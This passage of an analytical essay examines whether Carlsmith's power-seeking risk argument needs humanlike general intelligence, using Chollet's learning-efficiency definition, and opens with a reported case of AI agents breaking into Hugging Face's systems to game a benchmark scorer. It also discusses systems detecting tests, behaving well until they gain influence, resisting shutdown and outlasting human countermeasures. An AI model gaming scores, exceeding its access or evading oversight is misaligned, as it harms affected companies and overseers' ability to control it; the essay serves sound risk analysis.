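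If they broke into Hugging Face for the same purpose, this was convergent behaviour, because access to another company's systems was only a means to a better score. It isn't evidence of a drive to survive or to rule anyone. Experimenters had not designed the scenario to provoke this behaviour, which makes it more realistic than the laboratory tests but harder to interpret.

Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% on ARC-AGI-3 less than two weeks after the incident, but it comes from a different company, so we can't use its score to judge how efficiently OpenAI's agents learned. We would need scores for the same models, running in the same software. Even those might be misleading, because the agents worked together. Greenblatt estimates that there were about 1,200 of them, and a group that size can gather a great deal of experience in four hours, so it can learn quickly even if each member learns slowly.

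The ordinary explanations might each account for part of what happened. The agents' training text presumably included many accounts of break-ins, and a test that asks agents to attack computers may leave it unclear which computers are off limits. But neither explains why so much of the effort went into the scorer. Training is a stronger alternative explanation, because a system rewarded by automatic scorers may have learned to look for their weaknesses, whatever the task. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators of such incidents to ask whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour. Comparing versions of the model from before and after those runs would help answer this. A second comparison would keep the task the same but tell the agents that nobody will use the score. If they were pursuing the score, they should then put less effort into the scorer, whereas a habit from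 training might persist.

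## Which steps of the catastrophic-risk case need broad ability?

Breaking into one company's computers to get a better test score is a long way from taking control of humanity's future. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, sets out what would have to happen in between. His argument has six steps, and Thorstad gives them convenient labels:

1. Possibility: by 2070, people will be able to build AI systems that are powerful and agentic enough to be dangerous, at a price somebody could pay.
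2. Incentives: people will have strong incentives to build and use them.
3. Alignment Difficulty: it will be much harder to build such systems so that they never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would do so but still look attractive to use.
4. Power-Seeking: some of the systems in use will seek power in unintended ways and do great damage, say over a trillion dollars' worth in total.
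5. Disempowerment: some of this power-seeking will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. Catastrophe: that loss will destroy most of the value that humanity's future could have had.

Each step assumes the ones before it. In 2021, Carlsmith gave the Possibility step a probability of about 65% and the whole chain about 5%, which leaves roughly 8% for the other five steps together. By May 2022 he had raised the total to more than 10%. If one of the six steps needs humanlike general intelligence, the whole case needs it, even if the others require less.

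### A definition that leaves out "general intelligence"

The argument concerns systems with three properties, which Carlsmith calls APS systems after their initials:

- Advanced capability: the system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring a lot of power to whoever does them very well. His examples include scientific research, hacking, military strategy and persuasion.
- Agentic planning: it makes plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world, and carries them out.
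- Strategic awareness: its model is broad and accurate enough to represent what would follow from gaining power over people and its surroundings.

Carlsmith says that advanced capability doesn't require artificial general intelligence (AGI), human-level AI or superintelligence. He thinks the usual contrast between AGI and "narrow AI" mixes up a system's ability to learn tasks with its ability to perform them. An APS system doesn't have to learn anything new once it is in use, and it may consist of many smaller systems working together.

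By this account, AlphaGo has agentic planning because it uses a model of the game to choose its moves, but it has no strategic awareness because its model covers only the Go board. To be strategically aware, a system would have to predict the results of resisting shutdown or gaining more computing power roughly as well as a person could, and use those predictions when it plans. A language model that wrote an excellent essay about those results but didn't use any of it to choose its actions wouldn't qualify.

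The definition requires breadth, but mainly breadth of knowledge. Advanced capability can be a single skill, such as hacking, but strategic awareness must be broader because a system can't predict the results of resisting shutdown without knowing a fair amount about people, computers and companies. It could still know that companies keep backups without being able to run a company. The definition also doesn't require fast learning or reflection on one's goals.

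Bostrom requires broader ability than Carlsmith does. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he accepts that specialised software will keep getting better at particular tasks. But he says, in a passage quoted in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, that further, profound issues arise only with machines that have "enough general intelligence to substitute for humans across the board". Carlsmith requires less because a specialised system can also be dangerous. A system that is very good at breaking into computers and copying itself could spread widely, and one that is very good at biology could design a virus. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), also judge a machine by what it can do, specifically how well it predicts events and steers them towards an outcome.

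But Carlsmith deliberately chose a low threshold, so some systems that meet it may pose little threat. He knows of no capability threshold that is both necessary and sufficient for danger, and he doubts that one exists. In a footnote, he allows that the general worry about creating agents more intelligent than ourselves may assume a fuller automation of human abilities than his definition implies. His definition therefore doesn't settle how much breadth the case needs, because a later step could require more.

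Some critics think the case depends on an inflated idea of general intelligence. *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), an article in the *Journal of Cyber Policy*, calls AGI an illusion that distorts and distracts the governance of digital technology. That is a serious objection to any argument with AGI among its premises. Carlsmith's premises don't mention AGI, so a critic has to show that one of the steps assumes it anyway.

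### Would anyone need to build one?

Many useful jobs, such as language translation and protein classification (both Carlsmith's examples), don't seem to need a planner with a broad view of the world. The engineer Eric Drexler went further in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), arguing that AI could do more or less everything people want done through a large collection of services, each with a bounded task, with no single agent having all the abilities.

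Carlsmith accepts much of this. He imagines a company that automates its chief executive's long-term planning in a way Drexler might approve of. One system writes plans and another predicts their effect on earnings. A third predicts whether a panel of human judges would find a plan legal and ethical, and a fourth divides the plan into tasks for other systems. None of these systems is trying to maximise the company's earnings.

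Together, the services pursue an objective by making plans based on a broad model of the world, so the collection has both agentic planning and strategic awareness. Drexler is right that broad capability doesn't require a broad agent, but a collection of services could still be an agent. Much depends on whether the plans go to another machine or to a person who can reject them. Carlsmith thinks people could provide a useful check by doing some of the subtasks themselves. He also expects pressure to remove these people as the machines get faster, which Drexler disputes.

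The Incentives step therefore needs only enough ability to make an APS system more useful than the alternatives for some valuable work. Running a business is a plausible case, since it involves long plans and other people. Carlsmith cautions that claims of the form "humans use this ability for this task, so machines will need it too" have a poor record. He adds that it would be a substantial comfort if APS systems turned out not to be especially useful.

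Fast learning is one way for a system to be useful. There is little training data for designing a good railway network, for example, so it may be cheaper to build one system that can learn almost any job from a few examples than to train a separate system for each job. Developers would then have a reason to build something close to what Chollet means by an intelligent system. But if they found a way to train systems that learn slowly well enough for valuable strategic work, this step would hold without fast learning.

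### Wrong goals that pass the tests

A system needs very little ability to end up with the wrong goal, as the agent that collected keys and ignored the chests showed. Carlsmith describes an experiment by Ackley and Littman in which simulated creatures evolved to hide from predators in trees. They became so attached to trees that, once past reproductive age, they would starve rather than leave.

Designers can fix mistakes like these once they see them. Alignment Difficulty is about systems whose mistakes are hard to see, for instance because the systems behave differently during testing. This has happened even in systems with little or no intelligence. The computer scientist Charles Ofria wanted to limit how fast his digital organisms replicated. After each mutation, his program measured the new organism's replication rate in a separate test environment and deleted the organism if it replicated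 faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to recognise the test environment and stop replicating there. Ofria then randomised the environment's inputs. Certain tasks sped up replication, and the organisms evolved to perform them only some of the time, so some organisms passed the test.

None of these organisms understood that it was being tested. The trick spread because organisms that happened to use it survived. A strategically aware planner could do something similar without many failed attempts, if it knew how developers test systems and had a goal it could pursue better after release. It could get this knowledge from its training text, so fast learning isn't essential.

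Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in "AI as Normal Technology" (2025) that a system will have to prove reliable in less important jobs before anyone puts it in charge of something important. This works well against a system that misunderstands its instructions, because the misunderstanding will probably show up early, but less well against one that understands them and behaves well only until it has more influence. Carlsmith thinks people may also use systems they know to be risky. If a system can design a vaccine during a pandemic, somebody will want to use it, and competitors may feel they have to follow.

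He does think narrowness would help with alignment. A system that is good at cancer research but not at hacking, persuasion or military strategy is easier to control and may be just as good at finding a cure. It also helps if the system stops learning before it is tested, because a system that keeps learning can pick up abilities that the tests never covered and that give it new opportunities to gain power. Fast learning therefore makes this step more likely to hold, but the step doesn't require it.

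A system can have the wrong goal without seeking power. Carlsmith imagines a system that is supposed to supply electricity to towns A and B but supplies only A in certain storms. That could be very harmful for town B, but the engineers can correct it. It would be more worrying if the system broke into other computers to improve its calculations, or stopped the engineers from taking back the grid. To do these things, it would need a world model that includes the computers and the engineers, the skill to deal with them, and an objective that favours such actions.

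Carlsmith answers the objection that most people don't seek much power by saying that getting it usually demands too much of them. Few people devote their lives to founding a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a cheque for a billion dollars. Thorstad's distinction between wanting some power and wanting enough to disempower humanity also applies here, though it concerns an agent's motives rather than the breadth of its abilities. The trillion dollars of damage in this step is the total for all misaligned systems, so no single system has to be extraordinary.

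### Prevailing against people who adapt

Disempowerment is harder to achieve than the other steps because people will try to prevent it, so success depends on the strength of the opposition as well as the system's own ability. Drexler makes this point by distinguishing "supercapabilities" from "superpowers". A system that could break into any computer of 2021 would have had extraordinary power then, but it might have very little in a world where other AI systems had already found and repaired the same weaknesses.

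Narayanan and Kapoor make a related point when they recommend thinking about power instead of intelligence. People today aren't born much cleverer than their distant ancestors, but technology gives them far more control over their surroundings, and they will have AI to help them too. Carlsmith partly agrees. He notes that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice, and that a person without education or help might do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments.

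Stopping a power-seeking system may be easy at first. A laboratory could notice that its model had tried to open a Bitcoin wallet and shut the model down. After a serious incident, companies could withdraw products and governments could pass laws or sign treaties. Carlsmith mentions that nuclear accidents led countries such as the United States to use much less nuclear power, and that people don't clone one another. But people don't always adapt in time. Carlsmith also mentions climate change, which is still getting worse even though scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and the highest levels of government were discussing it by the late 1960s.

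In a long struggle against people who keep changing their defences, a system's rate of learning eventually matters more than its initial stock of skills. Suppose a system knows twenty ways to get money or computing power without permission, and people discover and block one every week. After twenty weeks it has none left. A second system that starts with only five but works out a new one every week never runs out. This advantage of fast learning is the best reason to think that the case for catastrophe needs humanlike learning after all.

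A slow learner might still win, in several ways:

- It could act before people adapt. If it used all twenty methods in the first week, later repairs would help only if it hadn't already gained enough power to prevent them.
- It could wait. Carlsmith thinks a system with long-term goals might behave well for years after its release, until the odds improved. Meanwhile, people might automate more factories, vehicles and weapons, which a machine could control more easily than ones that need human workers.
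- Others could do the learning for it. Developers who train a new version on recent data will also be teaching it about recent safeguards. If the new version has similar goals, it could resume the contest with up-to-date knowledge, much as each generation of Ofria's organisms inherited what had worked.
- Many copies could pool what they find. The agents in the Hugging Face incident used a message board, so one agent's discovery could help all of them.
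- People could hand over power themselves. A company that relied on AI for its accounts, purchasing and security might be unable to switch it off even after finding a problem.

The last possibility is the least like a war. In their replies to critics of *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne note that the more widely people use AI in the economy, the harder it becomes to get rid of. They also allow that relatively weak AIs could cause human extinction over hundreds of years. Having that long can make up for the AIs' lack of ability, provided that people don't regain control in the meantime.

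For this step, humans must lose power permanently, and a narrow specialist would struggle to make that happen. Carlsmith's list of useful means includes money, computing power, secrecy, human labour, social influence and new technology. An AI that excelled only at hacking could steal money and copy itself onto thousands of machines, but it would still depend on people to generate electricity and replace broken parts. If it could plan and understood this, it would have an instrumental reason to keep those people alive and working, just as it would to protect itself, at least until something else could do their jobs.

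A specialist in destruction needs less breadth, since a system that could design and release a deadly enough virus might kill nearly everyone with little skill outside biology and logistics. It would probably destroy itself too when the power stations stopped, so this route suits an agent that doesn't need to survive, or one that needs only a short time to achieve its goal. Several specialists could also supply the abilities that the others lack. Carlsmith's fifth step refers to power-seeking in aggregate, and humanity could lose power to many competing systems as well as to one.

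Even a fast learner would face limits that cleverness alone doesn't remove. Carlsmith points out that a system could outperform the best individual workers without outperforming the best organisations with the best tools. A chip factory costs billions of dollars and is hard to hide, and many experiments take the same amount of time whoever designs them. Carlsmith doesn't think APS systems that sought power on a large scale would necessarily get it.

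The opposition may include other AIs. States deter one another partly because each can do the others serious damage. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that people could deter machines vastly more powerful than themselves, but AIs aligned with human interests might do it for them. In a simple version of their model, each advanced AI has a 60% chance of being aligned. If one system dominates, people have a 60% chance of surviving. If there are very many equally strong systems, about 60% of them are aligned, and if the systems bargain instead of fighting, people can expect to survive with roughly 60% of the resources. Most people would prefer that to a 40% risk of losing everything.

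Cappelen and colleagues name three ways this could go wrong: the systems may fight, it may be easy to destroy humanity even when other AIs are defending it, or making a system safe may also make it weaker. On their model, the ability needed for Disempowerment also appears to depend on the defenders' tools. A widely trained slow learner might defeat people who have only today's tools but lose to defenders who use fast learners.

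Disempowerment therefore doesn't require any particular kind of intelligence, but it is the step where breadth and fast learning help most. Breadth lets a system replace the people it depends on, and fast learning lets it keep up with their countermeasures. Speed, numbers or human dependence on the system could substitute for either, though nobody knows how much would be needed.

The final step, Catastrophe, requires no further ability, because it is a judgement about the value of what has been lost. It would fail if the machines went on to create a very good future. Some people expect highly intelligent beings to converge on good goals, but Carlsmith thinks the idea that some goals are simply right is a bad reason to expect this.

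The table shows how the six steps apply to a superhuman game engine, a widely trained agent that learns new skills slowly, and a humanlike fast learner. The two broader systems are assumed to be able to plan and to be better than the best people at some work that brings power.

| Step | Least ability needed | Game engine | Widely trained slow learner | Humanlike fast learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
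| Possibility | One skill that brings power, planning, and a world model that includes power | Can plan, but lacks the other two | Meets the definition | Meets the definition |
| Incentives | More useful than simpler systems for some valuable work | Useful mainly for the game | Strong where there is plenty of training data | Strong even where data is scarce |
| Alignment Difficulty | Enough skill to misbehave in ways that tests miss | Can have a wrong goal, but is easy to correct | Can recognise familiar kinds of test | Can also work out new tests and gain abilities after testing |
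| Power-Seeking | Knowing a way to gain power and being able to use it | Only within the game | By means it learned in training | Also by means it discovers later |
| Disempowerment | A lasting advantage over people and their AI systems | None | Possible with speed, numbers, patience or human dependence | Easier, but not assured |
| Catastrophe | Nothing further | Doesn't arise | Depends on what replaces human control | Depends on what replaces human control |

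### Does AI have to improve itself?

Many people associate the case with an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems help build successively better AI systems until AI is far ahead of people. Thorstad's list of those who have defended some version of the idea includes Bostrom, Russell, the philosopher David Chalmers, and the early computer scientists I. J. Good and Ray Solomonoff.

Carlsmith's argument doesn't assume an intelligence explosion, though one would make Disempowerment more likely. He separates five possibilities that people tend to conflate: progress could be very fast, break with past trends, put one group far ahead, feed on itself, or come from a single system that rewrites itself. Any of these could make matters worse, mainly by leaving people less time to respond, but he thinks serious risks can arise without them.

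Chollet's 2017 essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion" disputes this premise. He argues from the no-free-lunch theorems that general intelligence does not exist. In his view, an octopus's intelligence is specialised in being an octopus, and a human's in being human. He also argues that intelligence is always part of a larger system, so it can't grow without limit in isolation.

Yudkowsky answered him in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where he works. He agrees that nothing can do well in every conceivable world, but says that some methods are much more general than others in the world we live in. One of his examples is a rule for predicting coin tosses. After M heads and N tails, the rule gives the next toss this chance of being heads:

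$$P(\text{heads}) = \frac{M+1}{M+N+2}$$

Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance of heads at 1/2 before any tosses and at 5/6 after four heads in a row. A program that always gives 73% does slightly better if the coin lands heads 73% of the time, but it can't adjust to any other coin. The rule's estimate will be close for any coin after a few hundred tosses. But if the tosses repeat the pattern heads, tails, tails, the rule only ever learns to give heads a chance of about one third, while a person soon sees the pattern and predicts every toss. People are more general than the rule, and the rule is more general than the fixed guess, although none of them works everywhere.

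This is a good answer to the claim that general intelligence doesn't exist, as long as "general" is a matter of degree. Chollet's point about the larger system is harder to dismiss. Yudkowsky's example of fast progress is AlphaGo Zero, which in three days taught itself to play Go far better than any human, without redesigning itself. But it could play as many games as it needed inside a computer. A system designing better AI would need chips and large training runs, and some of its attempts would fail, so it couldn't improve as freely.

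Chollet has since described intelligence as a conversion ratio with an upper limit, in a post that Towell quotes in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*. He compares increasing it to making a ball rounder, since a ball that is already very round can't get much rounder. Towell agrees that intelligence isn't a single quantity like height but thinks the rest is mostly wrong. The limit could well exist without making much difference to the danger. Suppose a system already turns experience into skill at 80% of the best possible rate. Better learning could then raise its rate by at most a quarter. But a thousand copies that shared what they learned could gather a thousand times as much experience, which would make them much more capable without making them more intelligent in Chollet's sense.

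An intelligence explosion might also require less breadth than Chollet supposes. He describes it as starting with a machine whose general problem-solving ability is slightly above human level. But a system that was superhuman at AI research and poor at everything else could start the same process, and the systems it designed wouldn't have to share its limits.

If Chollet is right that there will be no intelligence explosion, people will probably have more time to see weaker systems misbehave and to learn from it. Carlsmith calls such incidents warning shots and would rather they came early, but he doesn't expect them to be enough. Developers who penalise a system for lying may teach it to tell only the lies they can't detect, and more capable systems will be better at predicting what people will notice. The incidents could become rarer even if the systems are no safer.

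## Does defining intelligence as learning efficiency defeat the arguments or move the threshold?

Chollet defines intelligence as efficient learning. Bostrom, Omohundro and Carlsmith were mostly concerned with what machines can do, rather than how quickly they learned to do it. Someone who prefers Chollet's definition might therefore conclude that their arguments aren't about intelligence and can be set aside. We can test this by putting his definition into each thesis and checking whether the thesis still holds.

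### Fast learners and final goals

With the new definition, the orthogonality thesis becomes the claim that more or less any level of learning efficiency can be combined with more or less any final goal. Chollet's formal model makes this easy to accept. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, each task has a scoring function that rates the system's responses, and the system learns from feedback. Chollet assumes the system's goal is to produce programs that score well, and says he doesn't try to model why it should pursue that goal.

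Suppose a system works out how to win the game with five matches after playing it a few times. If we reverse the scores before it starts, it should learn to lose about as quickly, as long as the feedback is equally clear, so its learning efficiency doesn't favour winning over losing.

The model does include one set of values, because Chollet weights each task by how much skill at it matters, but the person doing the measuring chooses those weights. Someone who wants to measure humanlike intelligence would give no weight to counting sand, so a machine that quickly became brilliant at it would get no credit, though it could still want to count sand. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares definitions of AGI, likewise finds that Chollet's does not depend on whether a system sets its own goals.

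The instrumental convergence thesis also holds, at least in familiar situations, because a system's incentives depend on what it can achieve, regardless of how it learned to. Suppose two coffee robots have identical skills, but one learned its job from ten deliveries and the other needed ten thousand. The first is far more intelligent by Chollet's measure. But both compare 0.886 with 0.818, so both have the same reason to disable the switch.

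Slow learning might strengthen some of these incentives. A system that needs ten thousand examples to learn a skill has more use for extra data and computing time than one that needs ten. This isn't a general rule, since the faster learner may find more uses for what it gains.

Chollet also separates the intelligent system, which learns, from the "skill program" it produces, which acts. An algorithm that trains neural networks to play games is an intelligent system in his sense, and the finished network for a particular game is a skill program. He calls skill programs the "non-intelligent output artifact" of the process. A finished network that could break into any bank would therefore have no intelligence, but it would still be a threat to banks. Anyone who uses the word this way has to ask whether skill programs are dangerous, as well as whether intelligent systems are.

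### What Chollet has said about danger

In a June 2024 interview with the physicist Sean Carroll, Chollet said that the idea of AGI ending humanity rests on several deep misconceptions about intelligence. He called intelligence "just a pathfinding ability", which lets a system use its past experience to cope with new situations. In his view, a system can have this ability without having goals or values of its own, or autonomy, by which he meant the ability to perceive the world and act in it without human mediation. To create a dangerous machine, people would have to add all of these very deliberately, which he thought sounded like a bad idea. Without them, he thought, intelligence would be a tool, dangerous mainly because people might misuse it.

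The programme summary for MLST's *Pattern Recognition vs True Intelligence*, a November 2024 interview, similarly says he doesn't share some AI researchers' apocalyptic concerns.

Much of this agrees with the orthogonality thesis, because if intelligence doesn't come with goals, it doesn't come with good goals. Chollet was talking about intelligence by itself, while Bostrom and Carlsmith were talking about agents that already have goals and make plans. Chollet also told Carroll that a machine with its own values, goals and autonomy would start to be dangerous even before anyone added intelligence. On this point, he thinks danger requires less intelligence than Bostrom does.

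They differ about what people are likely to build. Developers already sell agents that plan and act on a user's objective. They may only want the agent to be useful, but training can give it a goal nobody chose. A system could therefore end up with everything on Chollet's list without anyone intending to build a dangerous machine.

His standard for autonomy was also demanding. He said that no existing machine was free of human mediation, if only because machines need a power supply. But a system that depends on people for power can still do a lot of damage, as the agents that broke into Hugging Face did.

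Chollet's own test has since come closer to measuring agency. The Decoder's *Francois Chollet on the end of scaling* described the planned third version of ARC as a way to assess a model's capacity to set and pursue goals independently. The test uses unfamiliar games, and each game's designer decides what counts as winning, so a system can work out how to win without having a final goal of its own. But to do well, it has to choose intermediate goals and pursue them over many steps without instructions. Developers who train systems to do this are building some of the agency that Chollet treated in 2024 as separate from intelligence.

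### A definition and a prediction

A definition can't change what a machine will do. Suppose a running coach defines talent as how much a runner improves per week of training. Someone who has trained for ten years may have very little talent by this definition and still beat a talented beginner. To predict who will win, we need to know how fast each of them runs now.

Chollet meant his definition to be useful for guiding research, and he doesn't claim that it settles such questions. He wrote in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that many definitions may be valid and that he wasn't offering the "one true" definition.

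However, the definition often comes with a prediction that a system with a lot of skill but little learning efficiency will fail when it meets something new. Chollet told Carroll that enough memorisation can reproduce the outcomes of intelligence, and that the way to tell the two apart is to present something new. He said that a first-year computer science student, who has seen very few programs, would still be much better at writing a program for a novel problem than a system that had seen all the open-source code in existence. The prediction is about how systems behave, so it could turn out to be false.

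Some evidence supports it. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 with hand-crafted software scored 97.1% on a known ARC-AGI-3 game and 0% on an unfamiliar one, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. The software's builders had presumably supplied much of the skill, which didn't transfer to the unfamiliar game. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the benchmark in July 2026. Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, contrasts that score with OpenAI's claim that Sol had carried out the final stages of training a smaller model by itself. Sol could apparently do expert work and still play simple new games badly.

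But the 7.8% partly reflected the model's working conditions. The test software discarded the model's reasoning after every action, which would slow a person's learning too. OpenAI reported a score of 38.3% when the model could keep its reasoning and summarise older material, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. Chollet accepted general-purpose settings like these as fair, as long as people report the settings and the cost.

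A system can also succeed and still get a low score. If it completes a level in five times as many actions as a person, it gets only 4% for that level. The foundation planned to cap attempts at five times the human number, mainly to save money. Outside the test, a slow learner might have many more attempts than that, or only one.

Chollet said in 2024 that a language model couldn't invent the solution to even an ARC puzzle, which a four-year-old could do. He allowed that a language model combined with a search program might be capable of invention. GPT-5.6 scores above 90% on the first two versions of ARC, so his claim about language models is no longer true of the best ones.

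GPT-6 Astra then did much better on the third version. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the standard test software lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep, and the run cost $26,000. The foundation also announced that Astra had surpassed human performance on 96% of the levels. These details may change, since the foundation revised five metrics after the launch, according to Constantin (2026) in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*.

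In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) is sceptical of the claim that Astra is AGI but finds the model impressive. He says the key question is how robust its new ability is. He expects it to have many problems with open-ended real-world tasks and to do best where someone can verify the answers.

### A project with a hundred steps

A simple model shows how much the prediction could matter. Suppose a project has 100 steps and succeeds only if all of them do. The system has seen most of the steps in training and completes each of these with probability 0.99. But k steps are unfamiliar, and it completes each of those with probability p per try. If it gets one try at each familiar step and m tries at each unfamiliar one, its chance of finishing the project is

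$$P = 0.99^{\,100-k}\,\left[1-(1-p)^{m}\right]^{k}$$

The term in square brackets is the chance that at least one of the m tries at an unfamiliar step succeeds. Let p be 0.5 for a slow learner and 0.9 for a fast one. They are equally good at the familiar steps.

With ten unfamiliar steps and one try at each, the slow learner finishes about 0.04% of the time and the fast learner about 14%. The fast learner is less than twice as likely to complete any single step, but about 357 times as likely to complete all ten. So Chollet's prediction can matter a great deal, even though the definition itself doesn't affect what either system does.

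The next rows change the circumstances and leave both learners as they were:

| Circumstances | Slow learner finishes | Fast learner finishes |
|---|---|---|
| Ten unfamiliar steps, one try at each | 0.04% | 14% |
| Two unfamiliar steps, one try at each | 9% | 30% |
| Ten unfamiliar steps, five tries at each, failures cost nothing | 29% | 40% |
| The same, but each failure has a 10% chance of ending the project | 13% | 36% |
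| The same, but each failure has a 50% chance of ending the project | 0.7% | 24% |

If broader training makes eight of the ten unfamiliar steps familiar, the slow learner's chance of success rises from 0.04% to 9%, although it learns no faster than before. Retries without penalty help even more. Without the broader training, five tries at each of the ten unfamiliar steps would raise its chance from 0.04% to 29%. The familiar steps would then be the bigger obstacle, because each still allows only one try. Allowing a second try at those too would raise the chance to 72%.

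The most doubtful assumption is that the learner can keep retrying without consequences. Trying to break into a computer system may trigger an alarm, and a machine that makes an obvious attempt to copy itself may not get a second one. In the last two rows, people have a chance to notice each failure and stop the project. The slow learner loses far more because it fails more often. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet mentions "risk efficiency" for cases where gathering experience is dangerous for the learner, and suggests that needing less information often means taking less risk. Here, a fast learner takes less risk because it makes fewer mistakes that people can see.

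The model also assumes that success at one step is independent of success at another. In practice, a system may understand a new kind of problem completely or not at all. Suppose the slow learner understands all of the unfamiliar part in half of its projects and none of it in the other half. It still completes half of the unfamiliar steps on average, but its chance of finishing a project with one try at each is now about 20% instead of 0.04%. Five tries leave it at 20%, because repeating a step that it doesn't understand doesn't help. So when successes and failures cluster, a single attempt is more dangerous than the model suggests, but retries add less danger.

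Real projects don't have a fixed list of steps either. A planner can look for a route that avoids unfamiliar steps, and its opponents can try to introduce new ones. The numbers are invented, so we can't use them to estimate how likely any real machine is to succeed.

### Do the arguments fail?

A sceptic could make a fairly strong case by combining Chollet's prediction with his view of intelligence as a tool. On this view, the world keeps changing, so a system that relies on stored skills will fail at anything as long and contested as taking control from people, even if it pursues goals. A system that learned efficiently might succeed, but it would have no reason to try unless someone deliberately gave it goals and autonomy.

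Some sceptics draw a more modest conclusion. In 2024, Chollet debated the limits of language models with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, including whether automating most jobs requires AGI. One person who found Chollet persuasive thought that language models were more likely to disrupt the economy than to cause a catastrophe. Safety researchers also have little to work with if general AI depends on ideas that nobody has had yet. Chollet told Carroll that planning for the risks of something completely unknown was rather pointless.

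This is a reason to doubt that people can prepare well, or that they need to start now, but not a reason to think that a machine of the right kind would be safe. Chollet wants people to invent efficient learners, and his prize competition exists to encourage them. He agreed with Carroll that a computer could in principle be as smart as a person. If one idea is missing, someone might find it suddenly, leaving less time to prepare than steady progress would.

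The arguments fail only if both halves of the sceptic's case are right. Slow learners would have to keep failing even with very broad training and many attempts, and developers would have to keep efficient learners from acquiring harmful goals of their own. The July incident is some evidence against the first half. Hindustan Times' *AI ‘doomsday’ debate* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol was among the models in the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in, although an internal research model was also involved. Slow learners might still fail to permanently disempower humanity. The second half requires developers either to give up agents that people want to buy or to learn to control agents' goals much better than they can now.

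### When the definition makes no difference

At the other extreme, one could say that Chollet's definition changes nothing. People who warn about superintelligence usually define it by performance. CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says* cites a petition that defines it as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. Learning an unfamiliar game from a few moves is a cognitive task, so a machine that met this standard would have to learn quickly, and nobody could dismiss it as merely skilled.

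The definition would also make little difference if training covered nearly everything a system was likely to meet. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, claimed in November 2026 that the gaps between AI and superhuman ability in every field are no longer gaps in intelligence but in "domain-specific know-how, plumbing and experimentation", as TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence* reports. If he is right, developers can remove many of the unfamiliar steps by supplying the missing knowledge and connecting the systems to the right tools. But Wang's company builds such systems, and fast learning may be most useful for experimentation, one of the gaps he lists.

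Easy, reliable checking can also make up for slow learning. On 20 November, the mathematician Levent Alpoge said he had found a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem, with the help of Anthropic's Claude. According to The Free Press Journal's *Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI*, the work has passed several important computer checks, and independent mathematicians reportedly consider the proof almost certainly valid. Claude could not have memorised the proof, because none existed before. But a failed attempt harms nobody, and a computer can reject a bad step, so a system can try many times. A human mathematician was also involved, so it is hard to tell how much of the learning the model did.

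These are favourable conditions for a slow learner. An attempt to gain power against people's wishes may have no reliable check and no harmless way to fail. The first row of the table shows that two systems with the same skill at familiar work can then have very different chances of success. Anyone who says that nothing changes has to show that the important steps are familiar, that mistakes have minor consequences, or that the systems in question will be fast learners anyway. Astra's results make the last of these more plausible than it was in 2024.

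### A threshold that depends on the circumstances

If neither extreme is right, the arguments still apply but the capability threshold moves. Suppose an agent values carrying on as before at 0.1, gaining power at 1 and failing at 0. By the earlier formula, it should try to gain power when its chance of success is above 10%. In the 100-step project with one try per step, the slow learner's chance is above 10% only if no more than one step is unfamiliar, while the fast learner's is above 10% with as many as 13 unfamiliar steps. They have the same goal and the same skill at familiar steps, but their thresholds differ because the fast learner is more likely to succeed at unfamiliar ones.

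This kind of threshold depends on how much of the task is unlike anything in the past, how much of it the system's training covered, and how many mistakes the system can make before someone stops it. For example, a slow learner that does a company's bookkeeping was probably trained on most of the kinds of entries it will meet, and its mistakes may go unnoticed for months. If the same system tried to get past security staff who changed their methods every week, it would face more unfamiliar steps and have fewer chances to get them right.

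So people can raise the threshold without changing the system. They can vary their safeguards, keep the details out of training data and have failed attempts set off an alarm. In the table, when the chance that a failure ends the project rises from zero to 50%, the slow learner's success rate falls from 29% to 0.7%, while the fast learner's falls only from 40% to 24%. Precautions that work well against today's systems could become much weaker as systems learn faster, even if their skill at familiar tasks hardly improves.

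Of the three answers, this one fits the evidence best, but it assumes that real routes to power include at least a few new steps that a system can't avoid, learn about in advance or safely repeat. Nobody has tested that assumption properly. Researchers could test part of it by choosing two systems that are equally good at ordinary office work but score differently on learning new games. They could then give both systems longer office projects, add unfamiliar obstacles and limit the number of mistakes allowed.

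The game scores might not predict much. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* warns that a benchmark built around one kind of puzzle may measure aptitude for that kind of puzzle rather than general intelligence. A system that learns new games as quickly as a person could still learn slowly in an unfamiliar company, where there are no levels and nobody tells it when it has succeeded.
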